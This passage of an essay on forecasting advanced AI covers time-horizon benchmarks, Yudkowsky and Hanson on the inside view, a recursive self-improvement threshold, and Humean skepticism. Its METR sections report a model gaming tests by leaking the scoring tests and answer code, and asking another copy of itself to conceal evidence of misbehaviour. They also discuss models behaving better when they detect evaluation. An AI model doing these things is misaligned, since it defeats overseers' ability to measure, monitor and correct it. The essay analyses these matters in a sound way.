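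Even the unit of measurement involves a choice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes in METR's January figures. Some of the fast progress since GPT-4o may have come from moving through this easier range, which models can only do once.

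### What counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For that date, the slowest of the three trends predicted a time horizon of about 11 hours and the fastest about 28 hours. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The lowest figure counts such attempts as failures, the highest counts them as successes, and the middle one excludes them, which removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

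The lowest figure almost exactly matches the slowest trend, but this is weak evidence for that trend. The figure's 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes both predictions. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

When models rarely cheated, "completes the task" and "completes the task by permitted means" applied to nearly the same results, so forecasters had little reason to say which one they were projecting. They now have to choose. Forecasts of how much useful work a model can do should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what a model might do when it ignores its instructions has more reason to study the cheating, but exploiting a flaw in a test does not show that the model could have done the work. The 270-hour figure is therefore a poor basis for either forecast.

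METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026, near the end of the year covered by the table. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the older tasks could not have distinguished 19 hours from 93. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did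 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Godfrey-Smith's question about samples applies to AI benchmarks. Testers prefer tasks that a computer can score automatically. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, because developers need to know which attempts to reward. Automatic scoring therefore makes a task convenient for a benchmark and also helps models become good at it. A forecaster who extends benchmark results to choosing a research direction, where success is slow and hard to judge, is relying on a sample that favours the models.

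Records from actual work support this concern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 35% for launching the training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. So "research task" is not a very uniform predicate, even within one company.

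In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from data like these that extrapolations from METR's benchmark greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that AI can do. He seems to be right about the present level, at least at OpenAI, where agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. But the success rate also doubled in seven months, so the same figures are weaker evidence that progress at work will stay slow.

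Cautious extrapolations fail too. One forecast used data from 2019 to April 2026 on problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that time horizons on these problems could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the problems, but the earlier forecast was clearly too low.

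### Good behaviour in tests

Developers test a model partly to learn how it will behave after release. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 10,000 tests. The results fit the hypothesis that it behaves well. They fit equally well the hypothesis that it behaves well when it seems to be tested, which predicts nothing about other occasions, and the hypothesis that it behaves well only when it seems to be tested, which predicts bad behaviour on all other occasions. The last hypothesis has the same structure as "grue", with "seems to be tested" in place of "examined before *t*". The philosopher Marcus Arvan has based a general argument about AI alignment on rival hypotheses of this sort.

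The rival hypothesis is silly for emeralds, which can't detect that they are being observed, but AI models often can tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models distinguished tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Recognising a test does not by itself change behaviour, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they believed they were being tested. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

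The choice of parent matters again. A forecaster who thinks of a model as a kind of machine will tend to project good behaviour whether or not the model is observed, because a bridge that carries a load during an inspection will carry the same load the next day. But agents often behave better when they are observed, as drivers do when they slow down for a speed camera. Machines can do this too. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Its engineers put that behaviour there deliberately, whereas a language model might acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it.

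More tests of the same kind cannot separate the two hypotheses, because every result comes from a test. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, testers need a sample whose collection doesn't affect behaviour. They can study records of ordinary use, or build tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. It is hard to confirm that a model cannot tell the difference, though, and such tests may stop working as models improve.

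OpenAI had told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse tendencies too. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outside testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to determine whether it had, and they do not get that access in an ordinary test before release.

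## Can reasoning from mechanisms do without precedents?

Many people who reject precedents for AI want to forecast what advanced systems will do from how they work. If they can do this without relying on the past, they have an answer to the collapse argument. Yudkowsky defended this method in *The Outside View’s Domain* but concluded that it has to rely on the past.

### Plato and the Moon landing

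Plato argues in the *Phaedo* that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, that life and death are opposites in the same way, and that the living must therefore come from the dead. He concludes that souls survive in Hades, the underworld. Yudkowsky rewrites the scene so that Plato cites research supporting the outside view. An invented character, Phaecrinon, objects that dying and falling asleep are processes with different internal workings. Plato replies that people always point out differences to escape a generalisation, just as software managers insist that their own programmers are better than everyone else's.

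Phaecrinon then brings up the first Moon landing. Very few of the possible arrangements of metal, tubes and explosive fuel would make a spacecraft that can land on the Moon. Engineers had to find one of them before anybody had made the trip, so they must have known a good deal in advance about how it would behave, without statistics on earlier trips.

Plato answers that the engineers assumed each screw and part would behave as it always had. Phaecrinon agrees, saying that "no one claims that Inside Views are generated purely from nothingness". He claims only that the engineers built a detailed model of the spacecraft instead of collecting statistics on whole cases.

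This concession defeats total rejection. Engineers who couldn't assume that screws will hold as they have before couldn't calculate anything about a spacecraft, and someone who rejects every inference from the past to advanced AI is in the same position. Broad rejection is only slightly more defensible, because much of what we know about computer chips, or about the companies that buy them, comes from outside AI.

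But the concession doesn't refute narrow rejection. The engineers relied on component regularities, which are about a system's parts and don't require the whole spacecraft to resemble an earlier one. Yudkowsky can likewise reject the comparison between AI and farming and still use what he knows about computers.

Plato also argues that the outside view justifies trusting such calculations, because engineers have often made them successfully, and that without such a record we shouldn't trust a calculation at all. Phaecrinon replies that Plato has now admitted his rule has limits and may as well accept tighter ones. That is a good debating move, but it doesn't answer Plato, since past successes do seem to be a reason to trust the next calculation.

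The real Moon landing also had more precedents than Phaecrinon suggests. Uncrewed spacecraft had landed softly on the Moon in 1966, and in May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed the mission down to about 15 km above the surface. The engineers calculated a great deal, but they also tested larger and larger parts of the mission before attempting all of it.

### Can explanations replace induction?

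A follower of Popper would say that Phaecrinon conceded too much. On Popper's view, engineers conjecture a theory of materials, test it, and deduce from it that a new screw will hold, so they never have to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones.

The physicist David Deutsch applied this view to AI in *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay on why researchers had not yet built artificial general intelligence. He recalls seeing thousands of dates, all in years that began with "19". He was not surprised when the first two digits changed to "20", and he expected the next "19" to be 17,000 years away. He expected this because he knew how calendars work, whereas simple extrapolation would have misled him.

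In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld. Another goddess with another reason to travel would explain winter just as well. The explanation that the earth's axis is tilted has few details that could change without spoiling it, and it also implies that Australia has summer during Europe's winter.

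The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised the main objection to Popper's position in *Rational Prediction* (1981). People can deduce any prediction they like from some theory, so anyone who has to act needs a reason to rely on one theory's predictions rather than another's. Popper advised them to choose the best-tested theory, but he also insisted that a theory's past performance in tests is no guide to its future performance. Salmon argued that passing those tests then gives nobody a reason to rely on the theory tomorrow, unless they infer future success from past success, which is induction.

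Deutsch would answer that the rivals are usually worse explanations. A theory on which gravity works for everyone except one person contains an exception that nothing explains, so people can dismiss it without counting how often others have fallen. This is a fair account of why nobody takes such theories seriously, but it doesn't remove Salmon's difficulty. People still need a reason to expect good explanations to make true predictions about cases they haven't checked. Even in the calendar example, Deutsch had to assume that people would keep using the same calendar, and his only basis for assuming this was experience.

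Popper and Deutsch also offer little support to someone who wants to forecast advanced AI. Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. Deutsch calls such attempts prophecy. Forecasts about AI systems that do research are largely forecasts about discoveries that nobody has made yet.

### Parts, combinations and surprises

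The engineers' method therefore still depends on the past. Anyone who predicts a new whole from its parts makes three assumptions, each of which needs different evidence: that the parts will behave as they have before, that a known rule gives their joint effect, and that nothing else will make a difference once they are together.

Engineers test many samples under the conditions of use to show that the parts will behave as before, because a screw that holds at room temperature may crack in extreme cold.

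Even perfect knowledge of each part is not enough to predict how the parts will work together. Suppose that a machine has 1,000 parts, all of which must work, and that each works 99.9% of the time. If the parts fail independently, the machine works about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). If every failure comes from a single cause that stops all the parts at once, such as a power cut, the machine works 99.9% of the time. Tests of single parts give the same result in both cases, so engineers have to observe parts working together.

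Mill saw that there is no general rule for combining causes. When two forces push on an object, physicists can add their separate effects, but nobody could add the properties of hydrogen to those of oxygen and get the properties of water. People learn from experience which subjects allow effects to be added in this way.

Evidence that nothing else will matter is the hardest to find, because a forecaster can't check for causes that nobody has thought of. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State understood steel, knew how to add up loads, and had allowed for a steady wind much stronger than the one that destroyed the bridge. In November 1940, four months after it opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck until it broke apart. The designers had treated the wind as a steady push and left out how a moving deck changes the force of the air on it.

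Bridge designers now test models in wind tunnels to look for surprises before building the bridge, and they can also consult many earlier bridges. So Plato was partly right about the inside view, because the assumption that a calculation has left out nothing important gets much of its support from a record of similar calculations. That record is a sort of reference class, even if the objects involved differ greatly.

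Yudkowsky came close to this analysis in an exchange with Hanson that followed *The Weak Inside View*. He wrote that causal reasoning can predict something that is, as a whole, unlike anything before it if that thing consists of "sufficiently similar parts put together in a new structure". His example was the first self-copying molecule, at the origin of life. Nothing earlier resembled it in the respect that mattered, but its atoms behaved like all other atoms.

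However, Yudkowsky doubted that he would have foreseen what came next. He thought a mind that had watched the universe up to that point might have expected the copying to stop at the edge of the tidal pool, and would have found the idea of a squirrel insane. This admission counts against confident forecasts from mechanisms as well as against analogies. The relevant facts about atoms didn't change when life began, but they would have been little use to anyone who couldn't work out what very large numbers of atoms would do together.

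### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky's recommendation depends on how well people understand the parts. If they can predict each part precisely, as with a Moon rocket or a computer chip, he recommends a "strong" inside view, which gives exact results. If a problem has the same causes as many earlier ones, he recommends the outside view. For something new, with changed causes that people understand only roughly, he recommends what he calls the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing loose conclusions only when the considerations overwhelmingly favor one side.

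He would therefore say of an economy with much faster minds that "things should speed up here", but not that its doubling time will halve. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he says that if he had seen how a hundred planets in roughly our situation turned out, he would talk about those statistics instead of using this method.

*Model Combination and Adjustment* repeated his three-way division in 2013 and described what to do in the poorly understood cases as still a matter of debate. The critics' main complaint was that the weak inside view lacked a track record. Hanson said that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out himself, which were not "proven over a history of applications to diverse events". Hanson's own concepts came from economists who had used them for decades to study growth and innovation. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, sums up Hanson's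 advice as not to invent concepts that apply only to remote subjects, and to make sure that the concepts one uses also work on familiar subjects.

Hanson also rejected the choice between shallow analogies and deep causes. A hammer's length and conductivity matter when we decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, while its colour and texture matter when we decide whether to hang it on the wall. Each description is useful for a different purpose, and neither is deeper. Hanson thought economists' descriptions of growth were useful for predicting what machine minds would do.

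Yudkowsky replied that people first need a causal theory to choose which descriptions to use. He contrasted two reasons for predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. The first is that other people have died after drinking it. The second is that hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the connection between nerves and muscles. Someone could use the second reason even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. But biochemists can use it only because they have studied many other molecules and nerves, and their concepts have the kind of record Hanson was asking for, which Yudkowsky's theory of self-improving minds lacked.

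Their practical disagreement was about whether a single AI, programmed by hand, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Hanson's demand for evidence seems reasonable here. A loose argument about causes may be enough to show that faster minds would speed up research. But a sudden takeover by one project depends on how much faster research would become and how soon rivals could catch up, and a method that avoids numbers is poorly suited to estimating either. Yudkowsky himself had trouble thinking of any historical case in which the weak inside view had competed with simple extrapolation, let alone won.

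Yudkowsky (2013) later tried to make the question more exact. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he proposed that people on each side write down curves for the returns on investment in intelligence and say which curves they think history has ruled out.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that used its own ideas to improve itself would either level off or take off, depending on whether the feedback was above some threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive such a threshold and try to estimate which side of it AI research is on.

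In the feedback loop they describe, better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The loop produces a "self-sustaining acceleration" if progress would keep getting faster even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power for training. In their simplified model, this happens when

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

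The three quantities are:

- *r*, the return to research, or the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort;
- *e*, the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks;
- *c*, the number of ECI points that models gain when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.

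Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles, they need half as much.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *c* at about 6.5 from the relation between models' ECI scores and their training compute. On that estimate, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. They put *r* at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if *e* is more than 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

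They have almost no direct evidence about *e*, so they estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain, and Anthropic's models have improved by 16 ECI points since then. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16 = 0.0866, or about 9% per point. The product is then 0.56, well below 1.

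In the model's equations, if the three quantities stay constant, a loop of this strength would still make algorithms improve more than twice as fast in the long run as they would without AI's help with research. But progress would slow if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

The 9% estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster engineers can't replace. The two figures also don't quite match, since the survey appeared with Claude Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8.

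The estimate of *r* could be wrong in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, but they cite others that range from 2.5-fold, for the largest models, to tenfold. Some of these cover only pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a large body of data, and others cover the whole process of making a model. The table shows the threshold under each figure if research inputs triple every year.

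| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop if *e* is 0.0866 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

With the tenfold figure, the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. That figure is relevant because companies spend their research effort on the whole process, not only on pretraining. But it doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. If the engineers' true gain was twofold, the strength of the loop in the last row falls to 0.59. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six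 months. If research inputs are growing faster than assumed but algorithms aren't improving faster, *r* is lower.

So we can't yet tell from the calculation whether the loop is below the threshold. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of its authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

### What the calculation takes from the past

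The calculation relies on much past experience, some of it from outside AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate each link in the loop from earlier AI models and the companies that made them. They build on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which is part of the growth research that Hanson had recommended to Yudkowsky. They also cite studies showing that a steady rate of progress takes more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

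The model combines the links by multiplying the responses along a loop. This is mathematically sound if the model includes the right links and the inputs really do combine into a single quantity called research effort. For *r*, the paper also assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, but acknowledges that this may not hold if the feedback becomes strong, which is when people would most want to use the result.

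The links could also strengthen or weaken. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI helps researchers to improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computing power at all, the other still needs as much as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this rise and stall a "growth spurt". Progress could also remain confined to tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and have much less effect on the rest of the economy. But they think *e* has been rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

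A strong feedback loop can still take a long time to have an effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the strength of the feedback, the growing difficulty of further improvements, and the delay before better AI makes research more productive. Developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help them build the next one, so a forecast of how soon progress will accelerate has to include that time.

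Direct experiments give some evidence about the weakest link. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a human about 16 hours of work, or costs $2,500. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the same task, starting from a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Although the human estimate is very uncertain and one small contest can't represent all AI research, the experiment compares humans and AI on work that researchers actually do.

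Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it may soon run out of apples, however fast it picks. The analogy is harmless because they don't treat the behaviour of apples as evidence about algorithms. They use the analogy to decide what to measure, and measurements can show that it is wrong.

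### Hume's case for experiments

Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Some of his followers conclude that arguments about superintelligence deserve much less confidence than they often get. Whether a superintelligent machine would destroy humanity is a question about cause and effect, and nobody has observed such a machine. In the *Enquiry*, Hume says that if an effect were "entirely singular, and could not be comprehended under any known species", he didn't see how anyone could form a conjecture about its cause.

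He also distrusted long arguments about practical affairs. In his essay *Of Commerce* (1752), he warned people not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something was sure to upset their reasoning. For example, if a forecast needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, all ten are right only about 35% of the time. The conclusion may still come true by some other route, so a long argument can be weak without its conclusion being unlikely.

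Anthropic took a similar approach in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). The company wrote that even the near future of AI is very hard to predict, and that predicting the safety of later systems without evidence is even harder. It therefore planned to study actual models and prepare for several possibilities, from safety being easy to safety being nearly impossible.

This is good advice, but it doesn't favour people who think AI will be safe. If nobody can know from argument alone that a superintelligence would be dangerous, nobody can know that it would be harmless either. Experiments have limits too, since a result about present models applies to more advanced ones only if nothing important changes between them.

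Hume's remark about singular effects also doesn't apply to AI as a whole. Advanced AI may be unlike any earlier machine overall, but it will run on chips, its developers will have budgets, and its research will depend on experiments that take time, all of which belong to familiar kinds. Followers of Hume should therefore not object to reasoning from mechanisms, as long as researchers measure the links instead of guessing them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much researchers' productivity rises when AI models become more capable, which would help replace their rough figure of 9%.

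## Do the reasons for rejecting all precedents undermine themselves?

People who reject precedents for AI usually give reasons. If those reasons come from past experience, these people may be relying on what they dismiss. How serious a mistake that is depends on how much of the past they want to dismiss.

### Where the reasons come from

One common reason for rejecting all precedents is that analogies have misled forecasters before. Henry Adams expected technological progress to reach infinity by 2025, and Le Verrier's success with Neptune led him to predict a planet that doesn't exist. These failures are relevant to AI only if people who forecast by analogy keep doing about as badly as before.

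Another reason for rejecting precedents is that AI differs from earlier technologies in features that have mattered before. Yudkowsky, for example, objects to extending Moore's Law past the arrival of superhuman machines because human engineers are among the causes of the trend. But people know only from past cases that trends tend to break when their causes change.

People also argue that intelligent agents are hard to predict, and that agents smarter than humans would be even harder. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His earlier essay had supported the idea of a radical break by comparing humans with animals, which he called "the best analogy that I see". Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try things out in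 their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster, and Vinge expected machines to repeat that jump. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who took part in the same mailing-list discussion, was more hopeful. He wrote that humans may be like ants to superhuman minds, but that ants can successfully predict some of what humans do.

A person could reject all precedents without appealing to experience, by arguing from the concept of intelligence. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent system can by definition find a way round any obstacle. This argument doesn't rely on the past, so it can't undermine itself that way. But the definition doesn't show that anyone will build such a system, and if Hume was right that people learn what causes what only from experience, the concept alone can't show what the system would do.

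### Contradiction, lost support and instability

Rejecting all precedents is not contradictory in itself, though critics sometimes say it is. It may be true that no past case gives any reason to believe anything about advanced AI, and someone who claims only this does not contradict themselves. They do contradict themselves if they add that earlier analogies failed and offer this as a reason to expect analogies to fail for advanced AI.

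They could drop that reason once it has convinced them, but then nothing would support their position. In *The Self-Effacement Gambit*, Jack Woods calls an argument self-effacing if people have good support for its premises but would lose some of that support by acting on its conclusion. One of his examples involves logicians who propose systems without the rule that if A proves B and B proves C, then A proves C. Mathematicians routinely use this rule to join proofs together, but these logicians argue that ordinary mathematics would survive without it. The available argument for that claim also joins proofs together, so anyone who adopted such a system because of the argument could no longer use it.

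Woods holds that it is irrational to change one's beliefs because of a self-effacing argument, since a person who does so can no longer justify the change by citing the reasons that led to it. Accepting both the premises and the conclusion of such an argument means accepting a claim while also accepting that nothing justifies it.

Total rejection has this fault when people base it on the failure of earlier analogies. Anyone who cites those failures as a warning about advanced AI is drawing an inference from the past to advanced AI, and total rejection excludes all such inferences. In *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, the philosopher David Wallace (2022) examines a more drastic case, in which a theory implies that the apparent evidence for it is probably mistaken. He concludes that the evidence doesn't support the theory. Someone who rejects all precedents can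 still believe that Adams's forecast failed, but can't use the failure to learn anything about AI.

Broad rejection excludes all evidence from outside AI, so a broad rejecter can't cite Adams or Neptune either. They could cite failed forecasts about AI itself, such as the one for problems solved without written reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra seems to have overtaken years early. But that forecast extended a trend in earlier AI systems, the only kind of precedent a broad rejecter wants to keep.

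Someone who rejects only whole-case comparisons can cite the record of failed analogies without undermining their own position, because doing so assumes that forecasters keep making similar mistakes, not that AI resembles coal or a planet. But the record would need to be much better than a few famous errors. People remember Adams because he was so wrong, and a fair count would include analogies that worked.

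A milder objection is that rejecting all precedents is unstable. Someone rejects precedents because they have failed before, then notices that rejecting them makes those past failures irrelevant to AI too. They start trusting precedents again, until they remember the failures. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) examined a similar loop in cosmology. Some theories seem to imply that most observers with our experiences are brains that formed by chance. Such a brain's memories would be random too, including its memories of the evidence for the theory.

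Elga starts with a simpler case. A person swallows a pill from a bottle that they are fairly sure contains aspirin, then looks at the label. It seems to say that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If they haven't taken the drug, they have no reason to doubt the label, which says that they have. If they have taken it, they can't trust the label, which was their only reason to think so.

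The loop disappears once the person asks how likely this experience was under each hypothesis. Suppose they were certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could distort their sight. They could seem to read "Labelscramble" only if they had taken it, so they should be certain that they took it. Suppose instead that the bottle may have been mislabelled with the name of some real drug, and that Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters. Seeing a real drug's name is almost decisive evidence that they haven't taken Labelscramble. In both cases they learn something from the label without first assuming that their sight is accurate.

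People can likewise use the results of a forecasting method to learn that it is unreliable. Suppose someone checks 20 independent forecasts by analogy and finds that 4 came true. This result is about 17 million (4¹²) times as likely if such forecasts succeed 20% of the time as if they succeed 80% of the time. The person doesn't have to trust any of the analogies to see this. A narrow rejecter can apply the lesson to advanced AI by assuming that forecasts about it succeed at a similar rate, but a total rejecter can't make that assumption.

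### Can the skeptic discard the premises?

A skeptic may reply that one can use an argument without believing its premises. In a *reductio ad absurdum*, for example, a mathematician proves that there is no largest prime number by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. The skeptic can likewise suppose that the past is a guide to advanced AI. The past includes many failed forecasts about new technologies. So if the past is a guide, we should infer from it that it is not a guide, which contradicts the supposition.

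Woods thinks that people who defend self-effacing arguments in this way confuse supposing a premise with asserting it. The mathematician only supposes that there is a largest prime, whereas most people who mention failed analogies offer them as evidence. This is a fair reply to those people, but a careful skeptic can suppose the premise without asserting it.

The careful version has a different weakness. It works only if past inferences have all failed, but if the past is a guide, its successes count as evidence too. Physicists correctly calculated how long a satellite would take to orbit the earth, and engineers routinely calculate the speed of a new chip from its transistors. Supposing that the past is a guide therefore leads people to trust some inferences and distrust others, which is not absurd.

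In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, another section of the *Treatise*, Hume compared the skeptic to a rebel who shelters under the protection of the ruler he wants to depose. The skeptic uses reason to prove that reason is weak, so his argument has only as much authority as reason has. Hume called the argument "a patent under her hand and seal", meaning a document issued on reason's authority. As the argument weakens reason, it weakens itself by the same amount, until neither has any authority left.

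Hume didn't regard this as a victory for reason. He complained about people who dismiss skeptics by saying that a strong skeptical argument proves the strength of reason and a weak one can do no harm. If skeptical arguments destroyed themselves only after destroying every other belief, they would do so too late to save any of those beliefs. Likewise, showing that someone's reasons for rejecting precedents undermine themselves doesn't show that any precedent is good.

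In the same section, Hume argued that people should keep "a kind of history" of the times when their understanding has deceived them, and lower their confidence to match. But their estimate of their own reliability might be wrong, and so might their estimate of that estimate. He thought that each new doubt must reduce their confidence further until none remained. The last step is a mistake, because an endless series of reductions can leave confidence well above zero. If someone starts with 90% confidence and successive doubts multiply it by 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and so on, it never falls below 89%. Forecasters can therefore take their past errors seriously, including errors in judging their errors, without losing all confidence in their forecasts.

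Even a successful reductio would be of little use for prediction. It would show that the past is no guide to advanced AI. The skeptic could stop there, but anyone who goes on to say that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, or probably won't, needs premises they still accept.

Woods also warns people who trust precedents that their view has a serious fault if their methods, applied to their own record, suggest that the methods work badly. This holds even if it would be irrational to abandon the methods because of an argument that depends on them. An opponent's inconsistency should not reassure a forecaster in this position.

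### Halley's Comet and the decline of prediction

The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosopher Mark Walker defend a limited distrust of induction, and they defend it on inductive grounds. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain’t What It Used to Be*, argue from two premises:

- As technology advances, intentional action affects, or could affect, more of the universe.
- The parts of the universe that intelligent behaviour can affect are less predictable than the parts it can't.

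They conclude that people will become less able to predict the course of the universe. They call this argument the "pessimistic meta-induction" because it is an induction about how well induction will work.

Halley's Comet last came closest to the sun on 9 February 1986, and astronomers expect its next closest approach on 28 July 2061. Forecasting the 1986 approach in 1945 and the 2061 approach in 2020 both meant predicting 41 years ahead. Astronomers had better instruments and methods in 2020, but Ćirković and Walker think the later forecast deserves less confidence, because by 2061 many more countries and companies will be able to knock a comet off course. They imagine a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions that sends up a bomb to do this.

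Their evidence for the second premise is that natural scientists have a much better record of prediction than social scientists. Halley correctly predicted in 1705 that his comet would return in late 1758 or early 1759, while Marx wrongly predicted that capitalism would collapse into communism. Climate forecasts combine the two kinds of science. According to Ćirković and Walker, forecasts of warming vary much more with assumptions about future policy and technology than with the choice of physical model.

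They read Hume as holding that people have no reason either to believe or to disbelieve that nature will remain uniform, whereas they think there is reason to disbelieve it. Unlike Hume's argument, theirs could show that forecasts about AI are less reliable than others, because it applies specifically to things that intelligent agents can alter. They expect humans or their successors to create minds that are to humans as humans are to apes, and such minds would make much more of the world hard to predict.

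Ćirković and Walker use three imaginary universes to illustrate how much predictability might be lost. In each, someone turns over playing cards. In the first, nobody ever reshuffles the deck, so after one pass an observer can name every card in advance. In the second, someone reshuffles after each full pass, and an observer who remembers the cards already drawn will name the next one correctly about 9% of the time on average. In the third, someone puts each card back and reshuffles before drawing again, and the observer is right 1 time in 52, or about 2%. They think that our universe is moving from the first type towards the second, and perhaps eventually to the third. Even in the third, the observer knows that the next card will come from the same deck.

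An obvious objection is that they are predicting the future while claiming that predictions will get worse. They answer that theirs is a prediction about predictions, and that a weather forecaster could say without contradiction that the weather will become harder to forecast. This isn't quite enough, because they also predict that technology will keep advancing, which depends on what intelligent agents do. They admit this, but say the prediction is very imprecise, like predicting that a coin won't land on its edge. Their better defence is that they never claimed all predictions will fail. They accept that some will remain very accurate, and that the decline may take centuries or longer to show its full effects.

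So the argument doesn't undermine itself, but its second premise is too simple, because agents often use their control to keep things steady. A room with a thermostat has a more predictable temperature than a field. If astronomers found a comet heading for a city, the power to deflect it would make the outcome less predictable only if some people wanted it to hit. Control makes the world harder to predict when agents' aims conflict, change or are unknown to others. That may well be true of advanced AI, but the claim needs its own evidence.

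The loss of predictability can also be small. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would divert Halley's Comet, astronomers could still be almost certain of its return. The argument supports wider margins of error for long-range forecasts, especially precise ones. Ćirković and Walker mention the nineteenth-century fear that growing cities would be buried in horse manure, and a United Nations projection of world population to 2300 that assumed no significant rise in the maximum human lifespan. They recommend preparing for several possible futures, as an investor spreads money across assets. They also think vague predictions may be better than none.

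### "But AI is different"

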